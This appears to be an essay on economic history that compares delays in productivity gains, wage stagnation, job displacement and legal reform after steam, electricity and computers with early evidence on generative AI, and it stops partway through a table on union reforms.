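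Juhász and colleagues also found that early mill owners seem to have chosen the number of floors and the shape of the floor plan almost at random, while later mills had much more similar designs. In the early period, mills that entered later were more productive, even after allowing for their newer machines. If owners had mainly needed practice with the machines, the older mills should have had the advantage. Mills near productive neighbours also did better, but this pattern had disappeared by the 1840s and never appeared in metallurgy or paper.

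If reorganisation happens mainly through old firms closing and new ones entering, its pace depends on how soon bad firms fail and how easily others can copy the good ones. Both take time, and better machines cannot remove this delay.

### Electricity paid off after owners rebuilt their factories

Electric motors presented a similar problem, but in factories that already worked well. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, used engineering journals of the time to trace how American manufacturers changed over between about 1880 and 1930:

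1. At first, one steam engine or water wheel turned long metal shafts under the ceiling, and leather belts carried the power to each machine. All the shafts turned all day, however few machines were in use, and one breakdown could stop the whole factory.
2. From the 1880s, some owners replaced the engine with a large electric motor but kept the shafts and belts. At a Connecticut textile mill, a single motor drove 1,200 looms.
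3. In the 1890s, owners began to give each group of machines its own motor and a shorter shaft. General Electric's plant in Schenectady, New York, had 43 motors for about a mile of shafting. Each department could now start and stop on its own.
4. Finally, owners put a motor on each machine and took the shafts out. They could then arrange the machines in the order of the work, run cranes overhead and build lighter roofs.

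Switching to group motors typically cut coal use by 20–25%, but fuel made up only 0.5–3% of production costs, so this saved at most 0.75% of those costs. The gains from a better layout were far larger. In 1901, the engineer F. B. Crocker summarised manufacturers' reports that output had often risen by 20–30% or more with the same floor space, machines and number of workers. Owners pleased with their motors were probably more likely to report, so the typical gain may have been lower.

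Engineers saw the advantage of individual motors early, and by 1904 most observers expected such motors to drive nearly all large tools. Yet some people still defended group motors in 1926, and some older factories used electric motors to turn their old shafts until the 1960s.

The table combines figures from Devine's 1982 report, *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, with Atack and Bateman's data in *Power in manufacturing-horsepower of equipment*. The last column shows how much of the motors' capacity ran on electricity from outside suppliers instead of the factories' own generators.

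| Year | Electric motors' share of factory power | Output per hour (1879 = 100) | Share of motor capacity on bought electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1889 | under 1% | 127 | – |
| 1899 | 5% | 146 | 37% |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 36% |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 57% |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 64% |

Between 1909 and 1919, electricity's share of factory power doubled, but output per hour rose by only 12%. In the next ten years, the share rose by about half and output per hour by 72%. Output per unit of capital, which had halved since 1879, also rose by about half in the 1920s. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, attribute the surge to a new kind of factory, designed around electric power, that saved both capital and labour.

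In 1899, only 3% of American homes had electric light, and electric motors supplied less than 5% of factory power. David (1990) suggested that an observer in 1900 might have seen dynamos everywhere except in the productivity statistics, but dynamos were not yet widespread. Electricity's limited use is enough to explain why it had little effect on productivity at the time, even if factories had no trouble reorganising around it. The slow productivity growth after 1909 is harder to explain, because motors were common by then.

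Manufacturing also changed in other ways in the 1920s. Devine's 1982 report credits large firms run by salaried managers, as well as electricity, and gives the example of Ford, which cut the time from ore in the mine to finished car from 14 days to 3.4. *Gains from factory electrification* (Damron, 2025) reports that earlier growth accounting attributed to electrification between a quarter and half of manufacturing's total factor productivity growth from 1919 to 1929, which leaves at least half to other causes.

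Damron avoided the problem of national totals by studying individual factories in North Carolina, mainly 714 cotton mills. The share of the state's textile producers using some electricity rose from 5% in 1905 to 83% in 1926. Better-run mills might have bought motors sooner, so he compared each mill with itself before and after it electrified. Mills that electrified raised output and productivity. They also used more capital and energy, but this explained little of the increase in output per worker. The mills also did not switch to better products or add night shifts, so changes in how work moved through the factory are a likely source of the gain.

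If the gain was so large, why did many owners wait? Damron found three obstacles:

- Water-powered factories were less likely to electrify than steam-powered ones, probably because their owners had already paid for dams and wheels that still worked.
- Partnerships and individual owners switched less often than corporations, which could raise money more easily.
- Being near a hydroelectric plant made a factory more likely to electrify, but only within about 30 kilometres, because the grid was still limited.

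Firms were slow to use electricity well partly because they had to learn how to lay out their factories, a problem like the one the French mills had faced, and partly because of these ordinary problems of money and supply.

### Computers and the late-1990s surge

In 1987, Robert Solow wrote that "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Less than ten years later, the statistics changed. Crafts set his results for steam beside estimates by Oliner and Sichel for American business, in percentage points of growth a year:

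| Source of growth in output per hour | 1974–1990 | 1991–1995 | 1996–2001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| More computers, software and telecoms equipment | 0.41 | 0.46 | 1.02 |
| Better technology in making that equipment | 0.27 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| More capital of other kinds | 0.36 | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| Better technology elsewhere | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| Total | 1.36 | 1.54 | 2.43 |

Computing added 0.68 percentage points a year to growth even before 1990, more than steam did in any period. Yet Solow could not see its effect in the productivity statistics at the time. Crafts suggested that the real paradox might be how much people had expected of computers.

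The yearly contributions add up to about 27 points for computing in the 28 years to 2001, and 21 points for steam in the 150 years to 1910. American statisticians adjust computer prices for quality, which Crafts thought raised computing's contribution by a little under 0.2 points a year. Without that adjustment, computing would have contributed about 21 points, as much in 28 years as steam did in 150.

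The surge of the late 1990s is good evidence that firms bought computers, but only weak evidence that they had learned to work differently. In the table, computing accounts for the whole acceleration after 1995, but only because firms bought more equipment and progress in making it sped up. Gains from reorganising offices and shops should appear mainly under "better technology elsewhere", and that figure fell.

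One possible reason is that statisticians don't count the work of reorganising as investment. Suppose a firm with 100 workers makes 100 units a day. It then moves ten workers to redesigning its processes around new software, and output falls to 90. Measured productivity has dropped by 10%, though the firm is building something valuable. When the redesign is finished, all 100 workers return to production and make 115 units. Measured productivity is now overstated, because part of the output comes from the uncounted investment. This dip followed by a rise is the *productivity J-curve*. Agrawal and colleagues describe evidence from Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson that measured productivity in American firms fell in the early years after investment in information technology and eventually rose.

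During the dip in the J-curve, a firm that is investing wisely looks the same as one that is wasting money. American hospitals that adopted electronic medical records included both kinds. Those in areas with many health-IT workers cut their costs after several years. Hospitals without such workers nearby still had substantially higher costs six years after adoption and had gained little in return.

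Simple and difficult uses of the internet also spread at different speeds. A study of 86,879 American workplaces in 2000, which Agrawal and colleagues reinterpret, found that those in rural areas and small cities were somewhat more likely to use e-mail and web browsing, because cheap communication with distant firms was worth more to them. Workplaces in big cities were more likely to have complicated systems for managing resources and customers, because specialists who could set them up were easier to find there. A high rate of simple use was therefore a poor guide to how many firms could manage the difficult uses.

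### Whether the delays are getting shorter

On Crafts's dates, the delay halved from steam to electricity, and it seems to have shortened again for computing. In a 2025 article for the IMF's magazine, Niall Kishtainy concluded from Crafts's work that society had become better at using new technologies, and he expected AI to have an effect sooner than earlier technologies did. Crafts found, in *Artificial intelligence as a general-purpose technology* (Crafts, 2021), that the delay was substantial for steam and electricity, which implies a smaller one for computing.

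However, there are only three cases, and the result depends on the starting date chosen. The surge of 1996 came 25 years after the microprocessor appeared in 1971, but about 45 years after the first commercial computers appeared in the early 1950s. The longer delay slightly exceeds the one for electricity.

Studies of many countries cover more cases, but they measure the *adoption lag*, the time between a technology's invention and its arrival in a country. *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2010) estimated an average lag of 45 years for 15 technologies in 166 countries, and found that newer technologies had shorter lags than older ones. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) gives a similar average of 42 years. These averages include poor countries that received steam or electricity very late, so they do not mean that a leading economy will wait four decades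 for AI.

A technology can also reach a country without being widely used there. The same paper found that non-Western countries used technologies, on average, only 47% as intensively as Western ones. Shorter adoption lags are good evidence that inventions reach countries sooner than they once did, but they don't show whether firms reorganise any faster.

### AI: fast uptake, little visible payoff so far

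Individuals have taken up generative AI quickly. At OpenAI's developer conference in October 2025, Altman said that 800 million people, about a tenth of the world's population, used ChatGPT every week, less than three years after its release. *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (Bick, Blandin and Deming, 2024) found that about 40% of working-age Americans used generative AI two years after the first mass-market product, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and about 20% for the personal computer after three.

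The number of people using generative AI shows little about how much they use it. Narayanan, who argues in his talk *AI as Normal Technology* that AI's effects will take decades to unfold, compared the 40% with an estimate that generative AI assisted only 0.5–3.5% of work hours. He put the resulting gain in labour productivity at 0.125–0.875%, which implies that workers produce about a quarter more in each assisted hour. Measured by its share of work hours, AI in 2024 was about where electric motors were in 1899, when they supplied 5% of factory power. The AI figures are two years old, and use at work has probably grown since.

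Firms have adopted AI more slowly than individuals have. The US Census Bureau asks businesses whether they use AI, but it widened the question to cover any business function, so its newer figures can't be compared with the earlier, lower ones. Between surveys with the same wording, the share of firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, August 2026). If it kept rising by six points a year, half of American firms would use AI by about 2031, roughly eight years after ChatGPT appeared. Electric motors took 37 years from the first sale of electricity in 1882 to supply half of factory power. These milestones aren't equivalent, however, because a firm can count as an AI user if a few employees draft emails with it, while electric motors had to do half the work of driving factory machines.

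The effect on profits is harder to find. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves), up from 27% a year earlier. Over the same year, the share of firms reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37%. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) quotes an earlier McKinsey survey in which more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on company-wide profit. The two surveys measured different things, so they do not show that results improved between them.

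Profits can also understate the benefit of a technology, because competition can pass that benefit to customers through lower prices. When British mills mechanised, the real price of the finest cotton yarn fell from 1,091 pence a pound in 1785 to 76 pence in 1800. A survey of mill profits would have missed most of that gain. Competition could also explain flat profits among firms that use AI, although a large fall in prices should then be visible somewhere.

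Software provides better evidence, because programmers took up AI early and both their work and its results can be tracked publicly. Controlled studies found large gains on single tasks. In one, cited by Baily and colleagues, programmers with an AI assistant finished almost 56% faster. In another, call-centre staff became 14% more productive. Demirer, Musolff and Yang followed software from the writing of code to its use by the public. AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases of finished software by only 30%, and downloads did not rise to match, according to *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026).

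At the top of that range, a team does 2.8 times as much coding for 1.3 times as many releases, so each release takes more than twice as much coding activity. Some of the extra activity may be worthless, since AI can produce long code for a small task. Some may be held up in steps that AI has sped up less, such as deciding what to build, checking that it works and persuading people to use it. This second explanation resembles what happened in factories that fitted an electric motor to the old shafts, which improved the source of power but left everything after it unchanged. The figures alone do not show how much each explanation accounts for, and they cover only one industry.

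Baily and colleagues ask whether generative AI is more like the light bulb, which gave productivity a one-time increase, or the dynamo, which led to new factories and products for decades. They find signs that it is like the dynamo, including related inventions and continual improvement of the models, and they also think it can make research more efficient. This evidence does not show how soon the gains will come, and they expect firms to take a long time to integrate generative AI.

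As of October 2026, ChatGPT has been out for less than four years. Four years after Thomas Edison began selling electricity, American cities had about 250 of the first practical factory motors, and nobody could have predicted from statistics what motors would do in the 1920s. The lack of a payoff so far is therefore weak evidence against AI. Its fast uptake is equally weak evidence that the payoff will come quickly, because a chatbot is so easy to try. AI users don't need their own dams, new buildings or local power station, so two of the obstacles in North Carolina, old equipment and distance from supply, should matter less. Firms still face the French mills' problem, because nobody has yet had time to work out how to organize a company around AI.

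If that is the main obstacle, productivity should vary widely among firms that use the same models, and companies founded around AI should outperform older ones that added it to existing routines. If old and new firms gain about equally, the delay must come from something else, perhaps unreliable models.

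## What happened to wages and jobs

The Industrial Revolution did bring new jobs, but average pay in Britain rose very little for about half a century, and many people whose work machines took over seem never to have found anything as good. This happened even though firms took decades to reorganise, which should have given their workers decades to adjust. It fits poorly with Altman's use of the Industrial Revolution as a sign that people adapt quickly.

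### Allen's Engels' pause

In 1845, Friedrich Engels accused British industrialists of growing rich while their workers lived in misery. The economic historian Robert Allen later gave the name "Engels' pause" to the decades when output per worker rose and real wages (wages adjusted for prices) hardly did. Allen (2009), in *Engels' pause*, compared two series:

- Output per worker is total output, mostly as Crafts and Harley had estimated it, divided by the number of people with an occupation.
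- The real wage is the average money earnings of manual workers, which Charles Feinstein had estimated, divided by the cost of living.

Between 1780 and 1840, output per worker rose by 46%, while real wages rose by only 12% on Feinstein's estimate. Over the next sixty years, output per worker rose by 90% and real wages by 123%. Allen's growth rates for shorter periods, which use his own revision of Feinstein's price index, show that the pause in wage growth was worst between 1800 and 1830.

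| Period | Output per worker, growth per year | Real wage, growth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.26% | 0.39% |
| 1800–1830 | 0.63% | 0.00% |
| 1830–1860 | 1.12% | 0.86% |
| 1860–1900 | 1.03% | 1.61% |

Allen then subtracted wages and land rents from total output to calculate profits. By his estimates, the workers' share of national income fell from about 60% in the late 18th century to around half in the mid-19th, then returned to its earlier level by 1900. The yearly return on capital rose from about 10% to more than 20%.

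He explained this with a model in which savings come out of profits and rents. New machinery made capital scarce and therefore very profitable, and the owners of capital invested part of the higher profits. In this account the pause ended by itself, because by the middle of the century decades of saving had built up enough capital for wages to rise in line with output.

Other historians blamed bad harvests, the Napoleonic Wars and the Corn Laws, which kept food expensive until 1846. Allen thought his model worked well enough to make these factors look incidental. But he had chosen its parameters to match the British record, so a good fit is weak evidence against the other explanations.

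### The dispute over the figures

Crafts checked Allen's calculation and found that the same method gives a rise in output per worker of 39%, not 46%. Crafts (2020), in *Slow Real Wage Growth During the Industrial Revolution*, also listed the competing estimates of how much real wages rose between 1780 and 1840:

| Wage series | Rise in real wages, 1780–1840 |
|---|---|
| Feinstein | 12% |
| Allen, using Feinstein's earnings and his own price index | 18% |
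| Humphries and Weisdorf | 35% |
| Clark | 46.5% |

On Clark's figures, wages rose faster than output and workers gained the most. Allen replied that Clark's result depends on a new price index, some parts of which are better than Feinstein's and some worse. An index made from the best parts of both is much closer to Feinstein's, and even Clark's own index shows a pause. Crafts disagreed with Allen about much else, but he too saw no good reason to prefer the two more optimistic series. Writers still cite the original 46% and 12%, for example in Slugger O'Toole's *Artificial Intelligence and the Engels’ Pause* (2026), a blog post that warns of a second pause.

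The choice of prices also affects who seems to have gained. Suppose a mill worker's money wage and the price of bread both rise by 10%, while the price of cloth halves. If she spends all her pay on bread, she is no better off, but her employer has to sell more than twice as much cloth to pay her. Living standards therefore depend on the prices of what workers buy, while labour's share of income depends on the prices of what the country produces. Crafts calculated real wages both ways, with 1770 set at 100.

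| Year | Output per worker | Wage, in goods workers bought | Wage, in goods Britain produced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1790 | 104 | 109 | 98 |
| 1800 | 114 | 109 | 104 |
| 1820 | 116 | 112 | 112 |
| 1830 | 125 | 114 | 124 |
| 1840 | 144 | 127 | 140 |
| 1850 | 154 | 149 | 165 |

He started from a labour share of 55.8% in 1800. By 1840, output per worker had risen by 26% and wages, adjusted for the prices of goods Britain produced, had risen by 34%. Labour's share had therefore risen to about 59% (55.8 × 1.34 ÷ 1.26). Adjusted for the prices of the goods workers bought, wages rose by only 16%, and the same calculation gives a fall in labour's share to 51%, close to Allen's 49%.

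Allen had anticipated this objection. He repeated his calculation in money values, without adjusting for prices, and still found that labour's share fell from 50% in 1801 to 45% in 1841. But that result used older estimates of national income, and later evidence favours Crafts. Allen's later work on lists of families by social class put labour's share at 56.6% in both 1798 and 1846. According to Crafts, the share of profits did rise, from 17% of income in 1770 to 31% in 1860, but almost entirely at the expense of landowners.

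Crafts also argued that steam could not have held wages down, because it added almost nothing to growth before 1830. Overall total factor productivity grew by roughly 0.3–0.5% a year in that period, so there was little gain to share.

Meanwhile, population growth had risen from about 0.4% a year to 1.1%. By 1820, Britain had about 35% more people than it could have supported at constant wages in earlier times. Judging by past experience, each extra 1% of population cut real wages by about 0.7%, so wages should have fallen by about a quarter. Instead, they rose 12% between 1770 and 1820. Crafts considered this a good result for the time.

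In Crafts's table, average pay, measured in the goods workers bought, rose by less than 5% between 1790 and 1830. A worker would have had trouble noticing such a small gain over forty years. Crafts and Allen disagree about why wages grew slowly and who received the gains, but on either account the typical worker saw no clear improvement until at least the 1830s.

In a 2021 article on AI, Crafts concluded that the first Industrial Revolution is not a template for a technology that seriously harms workers' living standards. But the period is weak evidence either way about whether AI will harm workers. If wages stagnated because technology improved slowly, British workers never had to adapt to a technology that improved quickly.

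O'Connor (2026), in a *Financial Times* column that the newspaper *Al Bayan* published in Arabic, doubted that we can conclude much from these statistics. The data are patchy, and British workers had no legal unions, no general right to vote and no modern welfare state. She added that some of the fiercest conflicts were about health, working hours, child labour and independence, none of which a wage index measures.

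### Hand spinners

National averages also don't show what happened to people whose jobs disappeared. The largest group was the women and children who spun wool, cotton and flax into yarn at home. Schneider estimated in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology* that spinning employed about 700,000 people around 1770, or 8% of Britain's population. Between 1760 and 1830, machines raised output per spinner more than a hundredfold.

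Britain kept no unemployment statistics at the time, so Schneider compared reports from different dates about women's work. Arthur Young, who toured England around 1770, found spinning in more than half of the places he described. In 1834, a commission on poor relief asked parishes what work women could get. Of the 1,563 that replied, 34% reported little or irregular work and 14% reported none.

Among the places that appear in both sources, more than 40% had spinning around 1770, and only one had little or irregular work for women. By 1834, none had spinning, and half had little or irregular work for women.

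The commission was investigating poverty, which may have led parishes to stress the lack of jobs. Farms also needed fewer workers by then, as Humphries and Schneider (2018) pointed out in *Stranded spinsters*. The survey therefore cannot show how much of the unemployment spinning machines alone caused. But several parishes mentioned the loss of spinning unprompted, and there were far too few new factory jobs to make up for it. In 1851, less than 1% of the population worked in factory jobs that the new technology had directly created, and more than half of these workers were men and boys.

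Humphries and Schneider estimated that factory spinners in the 1790s earned about twice what hand spinners had. However, the early mills stood beside rivers in the Peak District and Lancashire, while hand spinners lived all over the country. The mills also had few jobs for men, so if a family moved for the wife's job, the husband might lose his.

Most of the loss therefore fell on women and their families, who became more dependent on a man's wage or on parish poor relief. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023) dates the effects from the 1780s to at least the mid-1830s, so a woman who lost her spinning work at 25 in 1785 could still have been affected at 75.

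Schneider noted that spinning was unusual because so many people did it and the machines were so much more productive than hand spinners. Most new technologies have displaced far fewer workers. That makes spinning a poor guide to the effects of a typical invention, though it may be a better guide to those of a technology that could replace several large occupations.

### Handloom weavers

Cheap machine-made yarn at first created jobs for the men who wove it into cloth at home. Allen (2017), in *The Hand-Loom Weaver and the Power Loom*, estimated how their numbers changed:

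| Year | Handloom weavers of cotton | Power looms | Cotton cloth woven by power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1780 | 37,000 | none in use | – |
| 1806 | 184,000 | hundreds | 0% |
| 1820 | 240,000 | 14,150 | 10% |
| 1832 | 227,000 | 100,000 | 55% |
| 1845 | 60,000 | 225,000 | 95% |
| 1860 | 10,000 | 400,000 | 100% |

Between 1793 and 1817, weavers earned almost twice as much as they would have if their pay had kept its old ratio to building labourers' pay. Allen argued that these high wages helped bring about the power loom. The first commercial version was slower than a good handloom weaver, so it was profitable only because weavers were so expensive. Without the high wages, inventors would have needed a loom about twice as fast before any factory could use it at a profit.

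Weavers' weekly pay rose from 75 pence in 1770 to 276 pence in 1805, according to figures that Crafts cites, but was back at 75 pence by 1830. Power looms cut pay for more than a decade without driving many weavers out of the trade. There were almost as many weavers in 1832 as in 1820, so there would have been little sign of trouble in a count of jobs. By the middle of the century, building labourers in Lancashire earned three to four times as much as the remaining weavers.

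An opinion article in The Irish Times cites the 96% fall in hand weaving as a precedent for AI. Allen's figures show the same fall from 1820 to 1860, but most of it came in the thirteen years after 1832.

### Threshing machines and the Swing riots

Farm labourers lost part of their year's work rather than a whole occupation. Before mechanisation, they earned up to half of their winter income by threshing, which meant beating grain loose from the stalks and husks by hand. A horse-powered machine raised output per worker about fivefold. Andrew Meikle invented the first threshing machine in 1786, but farmers bought them in large numbers only after 1810, when they became cheaper and more reliable.

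In August 1830, labourers began to burn property and break machines in the Swing riots. More than 3,000 incidents followed across 45 counties, and rioters attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830. The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences.

Bad harvests, the loss of common land and news of revolution in France also contributed to the unrest. In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) searched newspapers and farm surveys for mentions of machines and matched them with riots in 9,674 parishes to isolate the machines' effect. The chance of a riot was 13.6% in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% in those with one.

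Farmers might have avoided buying machines where they expected trouble, so Caprettini and Voth also used differences in soil. Soil affected how much wheat a parish grew, and early machines could profitably thresh only wheat. Parishes with more heavy soil had fewer machines and fewer riots, which supports the idea that machines caused unrest. This method implies more than six extra riots per machine, which is implausibly high given that the average parish had 0.3 riots. The estimate is probably so high because newspapers and surveys mentioned only some of the machines, so each recorded machine stands for several.

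The article reports winter unemployment of 7.6% where machines had spread and 5.5% elsewhere. Its table puts average winter unemployment at 12.8%, so the first two figures are probably the increases from summer to winter. Caprettini and Voth found fewer riots near manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, so the harm machines did depended partly on whether people had other jobs to turn to.

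### How the speed of decline changes who must move

In a hypothetical occupation with 100,000 workers, forty-year careers and evenly spread ages, 2,500 workers retire each year. If employers stop hiring, the occupation disappears in forty years without dismissals, and young people choose other careers. If machines take over all the work sooner, some people have to leave mid-career, even if employers dismiss no one until then.

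| Years until the work is gone | Workers who have retired | Workers who must find something else |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 100,000 | 0 |
| 20 | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| 10 | 25,000 | 75,000 |
| 5 | 12,500 | 87,500 |

Some workers would also leave early by choice. If another 10% of the remaining workers did so every year, about 52,000 people would still be in the occupation after five years. Ordinary turnover helps a lot, but it can't absorb a change that fast.

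Under the same assumptions, about 72,000 of the 240,000 weavers of 1820 should have retired by 1832, but the total fell by only 13,000. Nearly 60,000 people must therefore have entered the trade while its pay was collapsing. Between 1832 and 1845, the number of weavers fell by 167,000. Retirement would explain about 74,000 of that drop, so more than 90,000 weavers must have left for other reasons, including early death. These numbers are rough, but a slow decline seems to protect workers only if young people stop joining the trade in time.

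### Total employment and the people displaced

An economy can replace all the jobs it loses without helping the people who lost them. In Britain, the number of lower-middle-class families rose from 253,000 in 1798 to 649,000 in 1846, or from 8.6% to 15.4% of all families. Crafts took this as a sign that the economy had created many new kinds of work. But probably few of the clerks and shopkeepers of 1846 had once been spinners.

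American telephone operators are a better case for separating the two, because researchers can follow individuals from one census to the next. Many young American women worked at telephone switchboards in the early twentieth century. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switching in more than half of the national network, at different dates in different cities. Feigenbaum and Gross (2024), in *Answering the Call of Automation*, used these differences in timing to compare cities that had mechanical switching with cities that didn't yet have it.

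They found that young women who reached working age after the change were as likely to have a job as before. Growth in office work and in lower-skilled service jobs made up for the lost switchboard jobs. But ten years later, women who were already operators at the time of the change were more likely than similar women elsewhere to be in lower-paid occupations or to have stopped working.

The Cato Institute's *Automation and the Fate of Young Workers*, a summary of the research, adds that the losses were modest in absolute terms. Many operators would have left within a few years anyway, often when they married. People who expect to spend forty years in an occupation have more to lose.

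AT&T also automated slowly. Inventors had produced mechanical switching in the 1880s, but the company began to adopt it only in the late 1910s, and the whole process took nearly a century (Feigenbaum and Gross, *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, 2021). While one city was losing switchboard jobs, employers elsewhere were still hiring operators. Workers may not have that option again, because any company with an internet connection can use a new AI model within days of its release. Researchers will also find it harder to measure the effects, since they will have few untouched cities for comparison.

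### Was the computer age unusually turbulent?

If technology were disrupting work along one accelerating curve, people should have moved between occupations faster and faster. Deming, Ong and Summers (2025) tested this in *Technological Disruption in the Labor Market* with records of American occupations since 1880. Their measure, churn, adds up how much each occupation's share of employment rose or fell. For example, if farming falls from 40% to 30% of all jobs and office work rises from 10% to 20%, churn is 20 percentage points.

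They found much less occupational churn from 1990 to 2017, when computers and the internet spread through American workplaces, than in earlier periods in their data. Around half of American workers were in farming in 1880, and no occupation since has been big enough to cause as much churn by shrinking.

This is good evidence against the idea that each technological revolution disrupts the labour market more than the last. It is weaker evidence that computers made little difference to workers, because churn doesn't measure changes within an occupation. A secretary in 1985 and one in 2015 count as having the same job, even though one typed letters and the other managed calendars and spreadsheets. Churn also doesn't distinguish between an occupation that shrank because people retired and one that shrank because they lost their jobs.

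Deming and his co-authors saw signs of faster change in recent years. Retail sales jobs fell by 25% in about a decade, probably because of online shopping. The share of workers in science, technology and engineering jobs had grown by more than half since 2010. Most of this happened before generative AI was widely used, so later changes in the mix of jobs may continue a trend that AI did not start.

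### AI and employment so far

The clearest sign of an AI effect is among people at the start of their careers. In *No Widespread Displacement* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. Their 2025 study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, had found a 13% gap in the records of ADP, which processes pay for millions of Americans. Employment of older workers in the same occupations had held steady or grown.

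Payroll records cover enough people to show a change in a small group within months, which an ordinary household survey could easily miss. The 19% gap compares employment in exposed jobs with employment in other jobs, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. If employment fell by 5% in exposed jobs and rose by 17% in others, the gap would be about 19%. Much of the gap could come from employers hiring fewer beginners.

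It is harder to tell whether AI is the cause. Lambert and Schindler attribute the weakness in young people's employment to remote work. The two explanations are easy to confuse because most tasks that a chatbot can do are screen work, which people can do from home. Beginners learn partly by watching colleagues, so a firm whose staff work from home might hire fewer beginners even if it never used AI.

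Brynjolfsson and his co-authors reported in 2025 that jobs suited to remote work did not account for the whole pattern. This is evidence against remote work as the only cause, but it could still be one of several. Timing could help separate the effects of remote work and AI, since remote work spread in 2020 and ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. However, interest rates also rose in 2022 and a hiring boom in software ended, which complicates this test. The best comparison would be between jobs exposed to AI that people must do on site and remote jobs that AI can barely help with.

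The Yale Budget Lab, a policy research centre, looked at the whole labour market instead. *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) compared how much the mix of American occupations had changed since ChatGPT's release with how much it changed in the early years of office computers and of the internet. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than at the same stage of the internet's spread, and some of the faster change had begun before ChatGPT's release.

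The payroll and Yale results can both be correct. Suppose young people in the most exposed jobs make up 2% of all workers. A 19% shortfall among them is about 0.4% of total employment, too little to stand out from ordinary changes in the mix of jobs. The Yale comparison can therefore rule out a large shift across the economy in the first three years, but not serious harm to a small group. It is also a lenient test, because computers and the internet had not changed the mix of jobs much by that stage either.

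AI could also affect employment through investment. The article in The Irish Times repeats Krugman's calculation that a $10 billion data centre in Virginia will sustain about 100 jobs, compared with about 11,000 if it employed as many people per dollar of capital as the rest of the American economy. (The article's figure of $700,000 of capital per worker implies more than 14,000.) But the average for the economy includes the value of houses and cars, and the comparison leaves out the people who build the data centre and its equipment. Data centres reduce employment in this way only if they take money from projects that would have employed more people. The article cites high interest rates and a fall in other construction, which are consistent with that but could have other causes.

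None of these studies can yet show what happens to people whose work AI takes over. Feigenbaum and Gross needed census records from ten years later to learn that operators had moved into worse jobs. So far, the payroll evidence fits an early stage of decline in which employers keep their experienced staff and hire fewer beginners. An occupation can shrink this way over forty years without dismissals. In the meantime, the people harmed are young people who trained for the work and cannot get a first job in it, and layoff statistics do not count them.

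## How fast laws and institutions caught up

Few of the spinners and weavers who lost their work to machines could vote, strike without risking prison, or send their children to a state school. Parliament eventually changed all three, but too late for most of these workers. People adapt to a technology partly through laws and institutions, as Altman said about cars, so the adaptation claim depends on how long those take to change.

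In 1922 the American sociologist William Ogburn coined the term *cultural lag* for the delay between a change in technology and the change in law or custom that it calls for. One of his examples was compensation for workers hurt by machinery. Germany had a national scheme in 1884, but American states began passing lasting laws only around 1911, although the idea already existed. Ogburn blamed ordinary obstacles. Many state legislatures met only every two years, and the workers who needed the laws relied on other people to pass and fund them.

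*Theoretical inertia in American sociology* reports that the idea was popular from the 1920s to the 1950s, although critics objected that it was subjective. Ogburn had seen part of this problem himself. Nobody can name the year in which the United States became industrial, so nobody can say exactly when it began to need a law on industrial accidents.

In 1980 David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at Aston University in England, argued that governments can easily control a technology early in its life but don't yet know what harm to prevent. By the time the harm is obvious, firms and customers depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. On this view a shorter lag isn't always better, since a quick rule may target the wrong harm.

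To compare lags, each case needs the same four dates:

- first use: the technology enters commercial or military use;
- recognised harm: officials, doctors or the press describe the harm publicly;
- first rule: a government passes a law, or several governments agree a treaty, to deal with it;
- first enforced rule: officials or rival governments begin to check regularly whether people obey.

### Factories, towns and unions in Britain

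Richard Arkwright opened his water-powered cotton mill at Cromford in 1771. In 1784, after an outbreak of fever at a mill in Radcliffe, near Manchester, doctors told the local magistrates that long hours and night work were harming the children there. Robert Peel, the mill's owner and father of the later prime minister, took the first factory law through Parliament in 1802.

That law limited apprentices in textile mills to twelve hours of work a day and phased out their night work. Local magistrates had to appoint visitors to inspect the mills, but the visitors were unpaid and seldom went. The law also covered only apprentices, mostly pauper children whom parishes had sent to remote mills beside rivers. When Parliament passed it, the industry was beginning to switch from water power to steam, which allowed owners to build in towns and hire children who lived with their parents. The law did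 not protect those children. An act of 1819 covered all children in cotton mills, but it provided no inspectors.

The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills, limited those under thirteen to nine hours a day, and gave four paid inspectors the power to enter mills and prosecute owners. The inspectors had about 3,000 mills to cover and no reliable way to tell a child's age. England did not register births until 1837, so no nine-year-old could have had an official birth certificate before 1846, and surgeons judged age by appearance instead.

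In 1847, Parliament limited women and teenagers in textile mills to ten hours of work a day. Some owners responded by working them in relays, so that inspectors could not tell how long each person had worked. An 1850 act stopped this by fixing when their working day could begin and end. Parliament had taken nearly fifty years to get from its first factory law to one that inspectors could easily enforce, and all of these laws covered only the textile industry.

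Public health law was also slow to catch up. Cholera reached Britain in 1831, and in 1842 the civil servant Edwin Chadwick published a report that linked disease in the towns to bad drains and dirty water. The Public Health Act of 1848 set up a central board, but the board could force a town to act only if more than 23 in every 1,000 inhabitants died each year. Parliament abolished the board in 1858. Until 1866, central government had no general power to step in where towns neglected their sewers.

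Reforms that gave workers more power of their own took even longer.

| Reform | First step | Later milestone | Years between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trade unions | 1824: Parliament repeals the ban on unions | 1875: peaceful picketing becomes legal | 51 |
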